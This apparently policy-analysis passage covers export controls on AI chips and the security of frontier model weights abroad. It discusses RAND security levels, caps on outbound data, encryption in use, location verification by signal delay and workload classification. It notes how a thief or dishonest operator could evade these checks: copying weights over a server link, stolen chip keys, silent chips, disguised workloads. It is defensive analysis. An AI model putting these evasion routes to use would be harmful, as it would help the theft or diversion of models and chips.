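Such terms usually refer to RAND's security levels. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. Each level is the security needed to stop one group, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Examples of measures |
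|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Very few people with access to weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
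| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, shielded rooms, two-person access |

(The SL5 measures come from the 2026 draft described below.)

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters for a site with local staff because SL2 does not cover insiders. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. RAND says the leading cyber powers can carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year but mount the largest operations only rarely. A government might well make stealing a model a top priority if it believed the model would decide a military or economic competition.

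RAND presents the levels as benchmarks and warns against treating them as a compliance standard. The experts agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what states can, and their views on physical attacks and bribery varied widely. An official should therefore trust a claim of SL2 more than a claim of SL4, even if both come with equally long lists of controls.

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, published the first draft of a standard for the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. To defend against this attacker, the standard puts the weights on a network with no outside connections, in "weight enclaves", small areas that run only approved code and can send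 out data only slowly. The buildings follow US construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding to stop electronic signals from leaking.

The authors doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and they are unsure whether any long-distance link can resist a state attacker. Both doubts are more serious abroad, where an American company has less access to background records and depends on local cables.

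### What frontier developers claim

Developers rarely state their own security level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, had to estimate it because the information was not public.

Some company policies give partial evidence of how well frontier models are protected. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Anthropic said these protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, so by its own account they fell short of SL4 and perhaps of part of SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends roughly SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with biological or cyber attacks, and roughly SL4 for one that could automate AI research. These are targets for future models, so outsiders cannot infer the company's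 current security from them. xAI claimed in 2025 that it could keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical information.

These are all the companies' own statements. No frontier developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its RAND level. The Task Force, whose contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which strongly suggests that nobody had reached it in early 2026. An applicant who promises SL5 at a new site in the Gulf or Malaysia is probably promising stronger security than any developer has in its home country.

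### Safeguards for a foreign site

The most detailed public list of safeguards is *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which BIS published with the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 for companies seeking approved status. Its terms are no longer required, but an official could still copy them into a licence. The table covers the main safeguards from this list and other proposals. The costs and warning signs in it are judgements, because no public source measures them.

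| Safeguard | Attack it addresses | Main cost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation by an American company | A local operator copies weights or admits hidden users | Less income and experience for local firms | Administrator accounts the company never approved |
| Vetted staff | Bribery, extortion and planted employees | Slower hiring from a smaller pool | Employees opening systems their jobs don't require |
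| Separation of tenants | One customer reads another's data | Chips that stand idle because others can't use them | Unexpected traffic between tenants' machines |
| Encryption in use | Administrators or malicious software read the memory | Some lost speed and harder repairs | A chip fails its identity check or runs unapproved code |
| Limits on storing weights | Theft of the developer's best model | Weaker or slower service for local users | A scan finds a copy missing from the register |
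| Incident reporting | Concealment after a breach | Staff time and embarrassment | An auditor finds an intrusion in the logs that nobody reported |
| Removal of Chinese equipment | Hidden access through hardware or updates | Replacement equipment and downtime | An unlisted device, or unexplained connections to its maker |

The 2025 guidelines restricted the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Outside the top-tier countries, approved companies could store those weights only in facilities that a top-tier company owned or operated. Since either condition was enough, a data centre owned by G42 could have qualified if an American company ran it, although G42 would still have controlled access to the building. An official who wants an American company in control should specify who employs the technicians and who can create administrator accounts.

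The guidelines' vetting rules excluded people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China and other arms-embargoed countries, and required extra checks on former employees of Chinese companies. They had no similar exclusion for people who had worked for the host state's intelligence service, so a former Emirati intelligence officer could have passed the employment check for a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The operator also had to run a general programme against insider threats, which might have caught some of these people. BIS wrote the rules mainly to keep Chinese agents out, so they need an addition if the host is also a concern.

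Approved companies had to stop depending on advanced chips and high-end networking equipment from Chinese makers, and on anything on the Federal Communications Commission's list of security risks, such as Huawei telecoms equipment. This rule is easier to check than most, because an inspector can read the labels. But the labels would not reveal whether an American supplier had bought the equipment from a compromised factory.

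The company had 30 days to report chips that were stolen, lost or tampered with in transit. That deadline is reasonable for missing chips but would be far too long for stolen model weights, because a thief with a fast connection can copy a large model in minutes. The developer needs to know the same day so that it can change keys and close accounts.

The guidelines required companies to cap how fast each interface could send out data. If a thief could still extract the weights within six months under that cap, the guidelines allowed users to reach the model only through a narrow, well-tested interface.

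If a closed model's weights filled 1.4 terabytes, the same as Kimi K3's, outbound data would have to be capped at about 89 kilobytes a second to ensure that extracting the weights took more than six months. A copy of the model writing 50 tokens a second sends out about 200 bytes a second, but 35,000 GB300 processors could run about 440,000 such copies. Their ordinary answers would total 88 megabytes a second, and at that rate all the weights could be extracted in about four and a half hours (our calculation).

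For a busy service, a cap on outbound data from the whole site is of little use, but a cap on each server works better. If a server of eight processors handles 100 conversations, it needs about 20 kilobytes a second, and a thief using all of that would need more than two years to extract the model. A thief who controlled 100 servers and took a different piece from each would need about eight days, so the operator also has to notice when many servers start sending data that doesn't look like answers.

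**Encryption in use** is the most promising safeguard against a host state, because it could let a developer run a model in a data centre it doesn't trust. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside its own protected memory. Before the developer releases the key, the chip has to prove its identity and show that it is running approved code, a process called attestation.

Current products don't fully provide this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's central processor for it, and that commercial suppliers don't try to stop physical attacks. A dishonest administrator working over the network would have difficulty reading the weights, but a government laboratory that can take a running server apart has a better chance. Better hardware takes years to design, so any site built with chips bought in 2026 will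 still need guards, cameras and American technicians.

### Which security terms are public

Officials have described several arrangements for the Gulf as strict, but outsiders can read only some of them.

| Arrangement | Is the text public? | Known security terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End User programme, October 2024 | The rule is public, but individual conditions were to be in letters | Security plans, customer lists, inspections, reports twice a year | Removed |
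| BIS guidelines of January 2025 | Yes, in full | Those described above | Programme removed |
| Microsoft's agreement with G42, 2024 | No full text | American technology in place of Chinese, penalties, arbitration | A private contract, which the export rules did not cancel |
| G42's "Regulated Technology Environment" | General descriptions only | Controls on access to American chips, according to G42 | G42's own system |
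| Licences for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | No | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | G42 no longer needs a licence, but Humain does |

The 2024 programme let trusted data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required applicants to describe their guards, computer security, staff access and suppliers, and how much compute each use needed. They also had to list current and potential customers unless the law prevented it, and agree to inspections by American officials. The host government had to give assurances too. BIS planned to name each approved data centre and its location in the regulations, so the public would have known who had qualified but not necessarily on what terms.

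The 2025 guidelines were much more specific. An approved data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server halls could not have windows. The site needed either a constant patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Several requirements, including dedicated machines for weights and an insider-threat programme, resemble RAND's SL3, but the guidelines did not require encryption in use.

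The central security requirements never took effect in practice. JD Supra reports that BIS had delayed them until 15 January 2026, and by then BIS had been declining to enforce the rule for eight months.

Microsoft's agreement came out of its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, which also gave Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, a seat on G42's board. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* reports that G42, which had worked with Huawei, agreed to use American technology instead. Smith later said that Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions" to get its own chip approvals for the UAE. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether those conditions addressed Emirati access to weights or only Chinese access to chips. G42's Regulated Technology Environment is also hard to assess, because neither a full list of its controls nor an independent audit appears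 to be public.

The Commerce Department gave no details of the November 2025 conditions. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* says the wider agreements with the two countries contain terms against diversion, but its sources declined to describe the security conditions on the chips. Humain had also publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full description of a site's defences would help an attacker. BIS could still publish the standard a company must meet, as it did in 2025, while withholding the details of each site's defences.

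The UAE rule of July 2026 contains no security standard for data centres, and Just Security warns that the US government now has less visibility and less legal authority to protect weights there. The rule makes it easier for the eight approved American companies to import controlled security equipment, such as thermal cameras. According to the Federal Register, G42's approval covers only advanced computing items, so G42 doesn't get that benefit.

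Since the November 2026 repeal, export law has contained no public security standard for foreign data centres that hold frontier models. American developers may still impose strict terms by contract, and have good commercial reasons to. An official who wants a standard has to write it into an export licence, but G42 doesn't need a licence.

### Running models only, or training them too

An American developer that rented 35,000 GB300 processors in Abu Dhabi could use them only to run finished models, or it could also train its next frontier model there.

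If the developer uses the site only to run models, not to train them, it can keep the site simple. The weights arrive encrypted, the software changes rarely, and customers send questions through one narrow interface. Local technicians can replace broken machines without logging in to them. The developer's researchers and training code stay in the United States. The developer can limit the damage from a breach by sending only its second-best model and forwarding the hardest questions to a data centre at home.

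A finished model is still worth stealing. If the developer puts its best weights at the site, a thief who takes them gets the same model wherever it was trained. Serving customers requires a constant outside connection, so this design can't meet the SL5 draft, which allows none. SL3 is a realistic aim with well-run separation and monitoring. SL4 would depend heavily on encryption in use, which has the physical weakness described above.

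Training puts much more at risk. Researchers change the code every day and need to look inside the model to find out why a run is going wrong, so the site holds the developer's methods as well as its weights, and many more people need access. The run also saves a series of checkpoints. In a common setup, one full checkpoint of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 40 terabytes, because it includes the data needed to resume training.

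Training doesn't need customers, which gives it one security advantage. In principle the developer could disconnect the whole site from the internet, bring in screened data on disks, and let researchers work from protected rooms. The SL5 draft describes a network of this kind. It would also keep each weight enclave in one building and require couriers to carry large transfers on encrypted disks, so the developer could hardly train one model across Abu Dhabi and Texas. These restrictions would slow research, and few developers would accept them while their rivals worked without them.

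It is better to use most foreign sites only for running models, and to keep the newest model at home until the site has passed independent tests. Full training is defensible where the developer controls the building, can vet staff thoroughly and trusts the host state not to take the model. France might meet these conditions for some American developers. Officials should require at least SL4 before a frontier model is trained at a Gulf site, and there is no public evidence that any site there meets it.

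### The Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones struck two buildings in the UAE directly, and that another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged its infrastructure.

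Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently. The Iranian drone strikes put two of the three zones in its UAE region out of service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, in calling this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. About 60 Amazon services failed, 404 Media reported that day, and the outage affected banks and other financial firms.

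Amazon first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused sparks and fire. The Stack reports that the company took nearly 36 hours to confirm the drone strikes. The explosions damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused more damage. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and advised customers to move their data out of the region. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also released a video threatening Stargate UAE.

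**Physical protection.** The measures in the 2025 guidelines, such as a patrol that arrives within 15 minutes, protect against burglars and would have made no difference to these attacks. Thicker walls, separate power supplies and dry fire-suppression systems can limit the damage from one drone, but stopping a missile requires the host state's air defences. The developer therefore depends for protection on a government that it may also fear will steal its models.

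Spreading the chips over distant sites helps more. If three equal sites share the work and the developer wants to be able to lose one, each site can normally run at only two thirds of its capacity. If the developer wants to be able to lose two, as happened in the UAE, each can run at only one third, and the developer needs three times as many chips as its customers use. By contrast, the finished 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi would hold $100 billion of chips at one address, at about $40,000 per processor (arithmetic).

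**Emergency removal of weights.** A strike can also expose weights to theft. Firefighters, soldiers and repair crews have to enter the building, the cameras may not be working, and damaged servers may be taken off site. The 2025 guidelines required a plan to prevent the seizure of chips but did not mention deleting weights in an emergency.

Where a site only runs models, the developer has other copies and just needs to make the local ones unreadable, which it can do within seconds by destroying the encryption keys. Ordinary chip memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a server that has shut down holds only the encrypted file. The developer should therefore keep the keys outside the host country, and each server should have to request them again after a restart and perhaps once a day. If an attack cuts the cables, the site then stops by itself, though an accidental cut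 also stops it.

A training site has a harder problem, because the newest checkpoint may exist nowhere else. Destroying the keys would protect the model from thieves but also lose all training since the last off-site backup. Sending a new backup over the network in the hours before an attack may not be possible. At the cap of 89 kilobytes a second calculated earlier, a 40-terabyte checkpoint would take about 14 years to send. A 10-gigabit link would cut that to about nine hours, but a thief could use the same link to steal the 1.4-terabyte model in under 20 minutes.

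The developer can avoid that choice by regularly sending encrypted disks out of the country, and their keys separately. If a courier leaves every week, a strike destroys at most about seven days of finished work plus whatever is in transit, or around a tenth of a 90-day run. The developer should also practise restoring the model from those disks at another site, since an untested backup may turn out to be unreadable when the original is gone.

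## Checking the chips and their use after delivery

The operator in Johor could keep all 20,000 of its GB300 processors in their racks and still break its licence. A customer with a Malaysian name might pass its computing time to a company in Shenzhen, or a retailer allowed to use the chips for ranking products might start training a language model. An exporter needs to know whether the chips are still there, who is using them and what for. Each question needs a different check, and the last is the hardest to answer from outside.

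### Inventories and site inspections

An inventory starts from the supplier's list of serial numbers, and the inspector can check a random sample rather than every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance falls below half, and the inspector needs a sample of about 300 to raise it back to 95 per cent.

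Inspections have to be unannounced, because with a week's notice an operator can borrow servers from a neighbour or stick copied labels on other machines. An inspector can detect copied labels by having each chip sign a message with the secret key its maker stored in it, though this doesn't work for chips still in their boxes. An inventory also goes out of date as soon as the inspector leaves, which worried American officials after they saw boxed hardware at Megaspeed.

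### Measuring distance by the delay of a reply

Location verification can check where chips are between visits, but satellite positioning is a poor way to do it. The signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

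The study prefers to measure delay. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The operator can't prepare the answer in advance, because nobody knows the number beforehand, and the signature shows which chip replied. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

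maximum distance = signal speed × (total time − signing time) ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from the Johor site after 6 milliseconds, and this type of chip needs at least 4 milliseconds to sign. That leaves at most 2 milliseconds for the signal to travel there and back. Signals in ordinary glass fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A cautious official would set the limit at 300 kilometres, using the speed of light in a vacuum (300 kilometres per millisecond), because radio links come close to it. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply.

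Most of the uncertainty comes from the signing time. An official who doesn't subtract it gets a limit of 900 kilometres, which still rules out China. But if the signing time varies unpredictably by 10 milliseconds, the limit can grow by another 1,500 kilometres, and the check only just excludes Hainan. Cables that take indirect routes also make a chip seem further away than it is. IAPS puts the method's precision at 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Georgetown University research centre's estimate of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Central Johor Bahru is about 25 kilometres from central Singapore, so the method could show that a chip had not gone to China, but not which side of the border it was on or which building it was in.

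Cheating is harder than with satellite signals. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner explains that an attacker can add delay but not remove it, so interference makes the possible area larger and draws attention. The method has other weaknesses:

- **Fast private lines.** IAPS warns that a reply over a dedicated fibre can arrive sooner than one over the public internet. An official who judges distance by typical internet delays could therefore place a distant chip too near. The speed-of-light limit avoids this mistake.
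- **Stolen keys.** Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can put it in another device in Johor, which will then answer for a chip in Shanghai.
- **Silence.** A smuggled chip doesn't have to reply, and a chip may also be silent because it is broken or switched off.

In practice, the most common of these problems is that chips stop reporting. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 faulty processors and 72 faults in their memory. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would lose contact with about five a day, or 1,800 a year, if every such fault silenced a chip. The overnight loss of a whole rack would stand out, but a thief could remove a few chips each week and report them as broken. The licence should require the operator to return broken chips to the maker or keep them for inspection.

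Location checks also conflict with the strictest security for model weights. A training site with no outside connection can't respond to a remote server, so it would need a trusted landmark server inside the building or frequent visits.

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### What Nvidia has deployed

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the delay method on H100s. According to Wccftech, Nvidia's service began as an option for customers and showed which country a chip was in.

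On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require this service, Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is about 1 per cent of the 10.4 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will have made in 2025 and 2026 (our calculation).

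The operator installs a small program on each server. Nvidia explains in a May 2026 technical description that the program reads data such as temperature, power and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud without changing anything on the server. The service also uses attestation to check, daily or on request, that each chip is genuine and unaltered. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the service can monitor an H100 but can't confirm its identity this way. The H100 demonstration relied on signed replies, so the limit may come from the service rather than the chip.

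The technical description doesn't explain how the service determines a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't published the exact method or a starting date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company hasn't disclosed any penalty for operators that refuse.

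Fleet Intelligence can help an honest operator prove where its chips are, but it is much weaker evidence about a dishonest one, which can delete the program or never install it on the servers it means to sell. Its value to BIS depends on whether Nvidia reports missing chips promptly and stops supplying the buyers involved. The announcement mentions data for BIS audits, but not automatic alerts.

### The Chip Security Act

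Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing people familiar with the talks, and notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The act is therefore likely to become law, but at that point congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the administration could still lobby for changes.

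Even if the act passes, it may not lead to location checks. The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". An earlier draft published by the House Rules Committee would also have accepted certificates from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound for the reasons given above.

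The department would have a year to introduce the first requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the president signed the act in December 2026, basic checks might not begin until the end of 2027, and stronger ones not until the end of 2030. The requirement applies when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so chips delivered earlier would not be covered unless they were exported or transferred again.

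The chip industry's main trade group, which includes Nvidia, argued in March 2026 that the tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, adding that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the act to pass, but Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory supports his account. Trade associations also want a trial at global scale before any mandate, according to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act and considers this demand circular. The industry has a better argument about reliability, since nobody has published a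 test of location checks against operators who are trying hard to cheat.

### The inspectors BIS has

Congress gave BIS $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. Besides chip checks, that money pays for licensing, rule-writing and the control of every other kind of sensitive goods. The 2026 budget would buy fewer than 6,000 GB300 processors at $40,000 each. In the early 2020s, BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, with one covering South-East Asia and Australia, and made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide. It may have added staff since.

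Malaysia alone has 117 data centres, its trade minister told reporters in November 2026, according to The Straits Times. An officer who visited one a week would need more than two years to see them all, with no time for Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. The task is smaller than that because many of the centres hold few or no advanced AI chips, but someone first has to find out which centres have them in larger numbers.

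Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites. This adds inspection capacity, but Nvidia earns money from the buyers it inspects, and its count at Megaspeed was 50,000 processors lower than the customs figures. It would be better for the licence to require the buyer to pay for an outside auditor chosen by BIS. BIS officers could then concentrate on sites where signed replies have stopped or the records are inconsistent.

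### Finding out who uses the chips

Operators and suppliers now have to keep much better records. BIS expects exporters to hold evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including for indirect ownership by restricted companies (National Law Review, 2026). The monthly reports on sales to American-owned buyers in Malaysia and the four other newly controlled countries must name the parties and their ultimate parent companies, and give the product, quantity and TPP. These reports help BIS follow deliveries but don't show who later logs in to use the chips.

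A customer list is unverified until someone checks it against other evidence. To bill customers and detect fraud, cloud companies already record which chips each customer used, for how long, how the chips were connected and how much data moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable today. An auditor can compare them with electricity meter readings.

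In a month of 30 days, the 20,000 processors in Johor can supply 14.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the invoices cover 9 million. At 2,000 watts for a busy chip and an assumed 600 watts for an idle one (both including cooling), the site should use about 21 gigawatt-hours. If the meter shows 27 gigawatt-hours, the extra electricity could keep about 5,700 supposedly idle processors busy all month. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as its own experiments or a fault in the cooling system, but it should be able to document this.

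The comparison does not work for smaller customers. A restricted company needs only 200 GB300s to reach the remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP, and these draw about 0.4 megawatts. That is 1 per cent of the site's 40 megawatts, and extra cooling during a week of hot weather could hide it. To enforce the threshold, an auditor has to rely on contracts, payments and login records.

**Payments** can reveal a customer behind the official one. If a small reseller pays a deposit covering all the hardware it rents, the auditor should ask where the money came from and request the contract under which the reseller received it.

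**Network traffic** can show that a Malaysian customer's users connect mainly from Shenzhen. A lack of connections from China does not rule out Chinese use, because users can route their connections through another country or carry the data on disks, as Chinese engineers did in 2025. Traffic between data centres is harder to dismiss. Two sites that constantly exchange large amounts of data may be running one job, in which case BIS would count them together.

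A customer can also split its work among several operators so that its usage at each stays small. Ansari notes that a company's billing records cover only its own services and leave out chips that an organisation owns and runs for itself. He describes a proposal for each operator to count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Someone would still have to add up the totals across operators, which BIS could do if licences required operators to report the same ownership details in the same format.

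### Telling what the chips are doing

An auditor can learn something about a job from its power use and data traffic, without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together for weeks. Traffic is heavy inside the cluster, but little goes outside, and the chips periodically save a large checkpoint to storage. In a service that answers customers' questions, demand follows users' daily routines, data flows in and out constantly, and each group of chips works mostly on its own. Many small experiments show up as short jobs that start and stop at different times.

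**Workload classification** uses such differences to identify the type of job being run. A program learns from examples of known jobs and then labels new ones, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and how heavily each chip is used. Ansari reports that such programs have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

That result is less useful for enforcement than it sounds. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are large training runs, and classifies both kinds correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs, but also about 50 other jobs, so more than four in five of its alarms will be false. An auditor can reduce the number of false alarms by looking only at jobs that use thousands of chips for weeks.

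The accuracy figure also comes from cooperative conditions. Ansari finds no systematic tests with customers who disguise their work, for example by adding pauses or useless calculations, and accuracy falls if a customer spreads its training over several providers. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling or financial simulations, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Small runs are also easy to miss. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be less than 0.4 per cent of the Johor site's total.

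Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because generating attempts at problems looks much like answering customers' requests. Classification is also little help with the exemption for recommender systems, since companies train and run those on the same kinds of hardware as language models. It can't reveal a model's purpose either, because a model that designs medicines may produce the same pattern of power use and traffic as one that designs poisons.

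Future chips might keep a tamper-resistant count of their own operations. The H100 already has internal counters, but Ansari points out that its designers meant them for finding faults and that software can access them. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. In 2026 and 2027, officials can use classification to choose which customers to question, but not to prove that a customer broke the rules.

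### What host states check themselves

A host state can send officers into a data centre on its territory without US permission. But Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 applies only to American AI chips that leave or cross the country, not to how chips are used inside it. An investment bank quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* expected the rule to have "zero impact" on data centres that keep their chips in the country.

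Under the disclosure duties of November 2026, which The Vanguard USA reported, data centres in Malaysia declare their chip imports. If Malaysia subtracts the exports it has permitted from these imports, it will know how many chips should still be in the country. Smugglers won't apply for export permits, so this figure is useful only if inspectors also count the chips.

Malaysia's existing figures are a poor starting point for an audit. Its 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, enough to run nearly 12 million processors at 2,000 watts per chip. That is more than Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will have made in 2025 and 2026 together, so much of the demand must be planned or reserved, or serve ordinary computing. In October the minister told parliament that data centres would have to pay for the electricity they contract even if they don't use it. This should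 bring contracted demand closer to actual use, making the contracts more useful to an auditor. In November the state official responsible for investment in Johor said he was unsure how much of the area's capacity was leased by companies barred by the United States.

After the United States put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, Malaysia's investment agency was told to instruct operators not to host or serve them. The minister said companies unwilling to follow American rules should not operate in the country. He also asked Nvidia to name its corporate customers, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. The request suggests that Malaysia relies on American companies for basic facts about its own data centres, while BIS needs Malaysia to give it access to them. Both would benefit from a formal exchange of sales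 lists for inspection results.

### Responses to a breach

BIS and the suppliers can respond with increasing severity. The circumstances in the table are recommendations, not legal tests.

| Response | When it fits | Effect on chips already delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A few chips fall silent, or bills and power use don't match | None |
| Suspended deliveries | The operator can't explain the problem by a fixed date | None, but the site can't grow |
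| Loss of approved status | Repeated failures, or a broken promise about ownership or customers | None, but new purchases need licences |
| Entity Listing | A significant risk of diversion | They still run, but lenders and landlords may withdraw |
| Withheld support and software | Chips in restricted hands, or an operator that defies earlier measures | They run on old software and wear out without replacements |

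Questions work best when they must be answered within days. If the breach concerns a tenant rather than missing chips, BIS should also tell the operator to cut off that tenant during the investigation. Cutting off access takes minutes and doesn't affect other tenants. A suspension is most effective when most of the order is still to come, as it would be under the four deliveries recommended for Johor. But it can also delay honest buyers, as would Nvidia's reported instruction to its manufacturers in November to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

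An Entity Listing blocks purchases and can also discourage banks from lending to the listed company. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his institution would not want to finance a blacklisted company, and a data-centre company with large debts may not survive without its lenders. Listing is therefore a strong threat against an established operator. But a shell company can close and reopen under another name, so BIS also has to trace its owners.

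American export law already forbids companies to service goods that they know were exported or transferred illegally, so withholding support is partly a legal duty. It would weaken a cluster slowly. Even if every fault of the kind Meta recorded destroyed a chip, a cluster without replacements would lose about 9 per cent of its processors in a year (our calculation). Refusing software updates would leave known security flaws open and make new models harder to run, but it would not stop a model that already works.

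Early detection therefore matters more than a severe penalty. A daily check can reveal a missing rack the next morning, but a yearly inspection may happen only after a tenant has trained a model and downloaded it.

### Proposals to disable chips remotely

A remote switch is the only response that would work directly on chips already delivered. According to Reuters, Foster proposed rules in 2025 that would stop a chip from starting up without a valid export licence. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of policy proposals, suggests "offline licensing", in which the chip would need a signed permission but not a constant connection.

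In a design Ansari describes, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits that store a usage allowance. Every calculation reduces the allowance, and the chip stops when it reaches zero unless the owner loads a new licence. According to the designer, 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. IAPS mentions a milder version that would slow the links between chips until the owner explained what the chips were being used for. With the slower links, a hospital could probably keep running a small model, but a large training run would become impractical.

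Nvidia rejects any "kill switch", and its objection is serious. Attackers could target a mechanism that lets Washington stop 20,000 chips, and a stolen signing key or a software error could shut down banks and hospitals in many countries at once. Governments that buy the chips would also have to trust every future American administration not to use the switch in a trade dispute. The sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026 has probably made that trust harder to win. Even the suspicion of a switch can affect sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged hidden controls in one of its chips, which Nvidia denied installing.

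The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left more intrusive mechanisms for later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

A state with a good laboratory might remove or bypass the circuits for an off switch, so the switch would be most effective against commercial smugglers. If a maker builds one, it should slow large clusters instead of stopping single chips, and buyers should have notice, a right of appeal and a published list of the grounds for using it. Chips on sale in 2026 have no such switch, so officials shouldn't approve a shipment on the assumption that someone could turn the chips off later.

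## Finding who has authority over frontier training abroad

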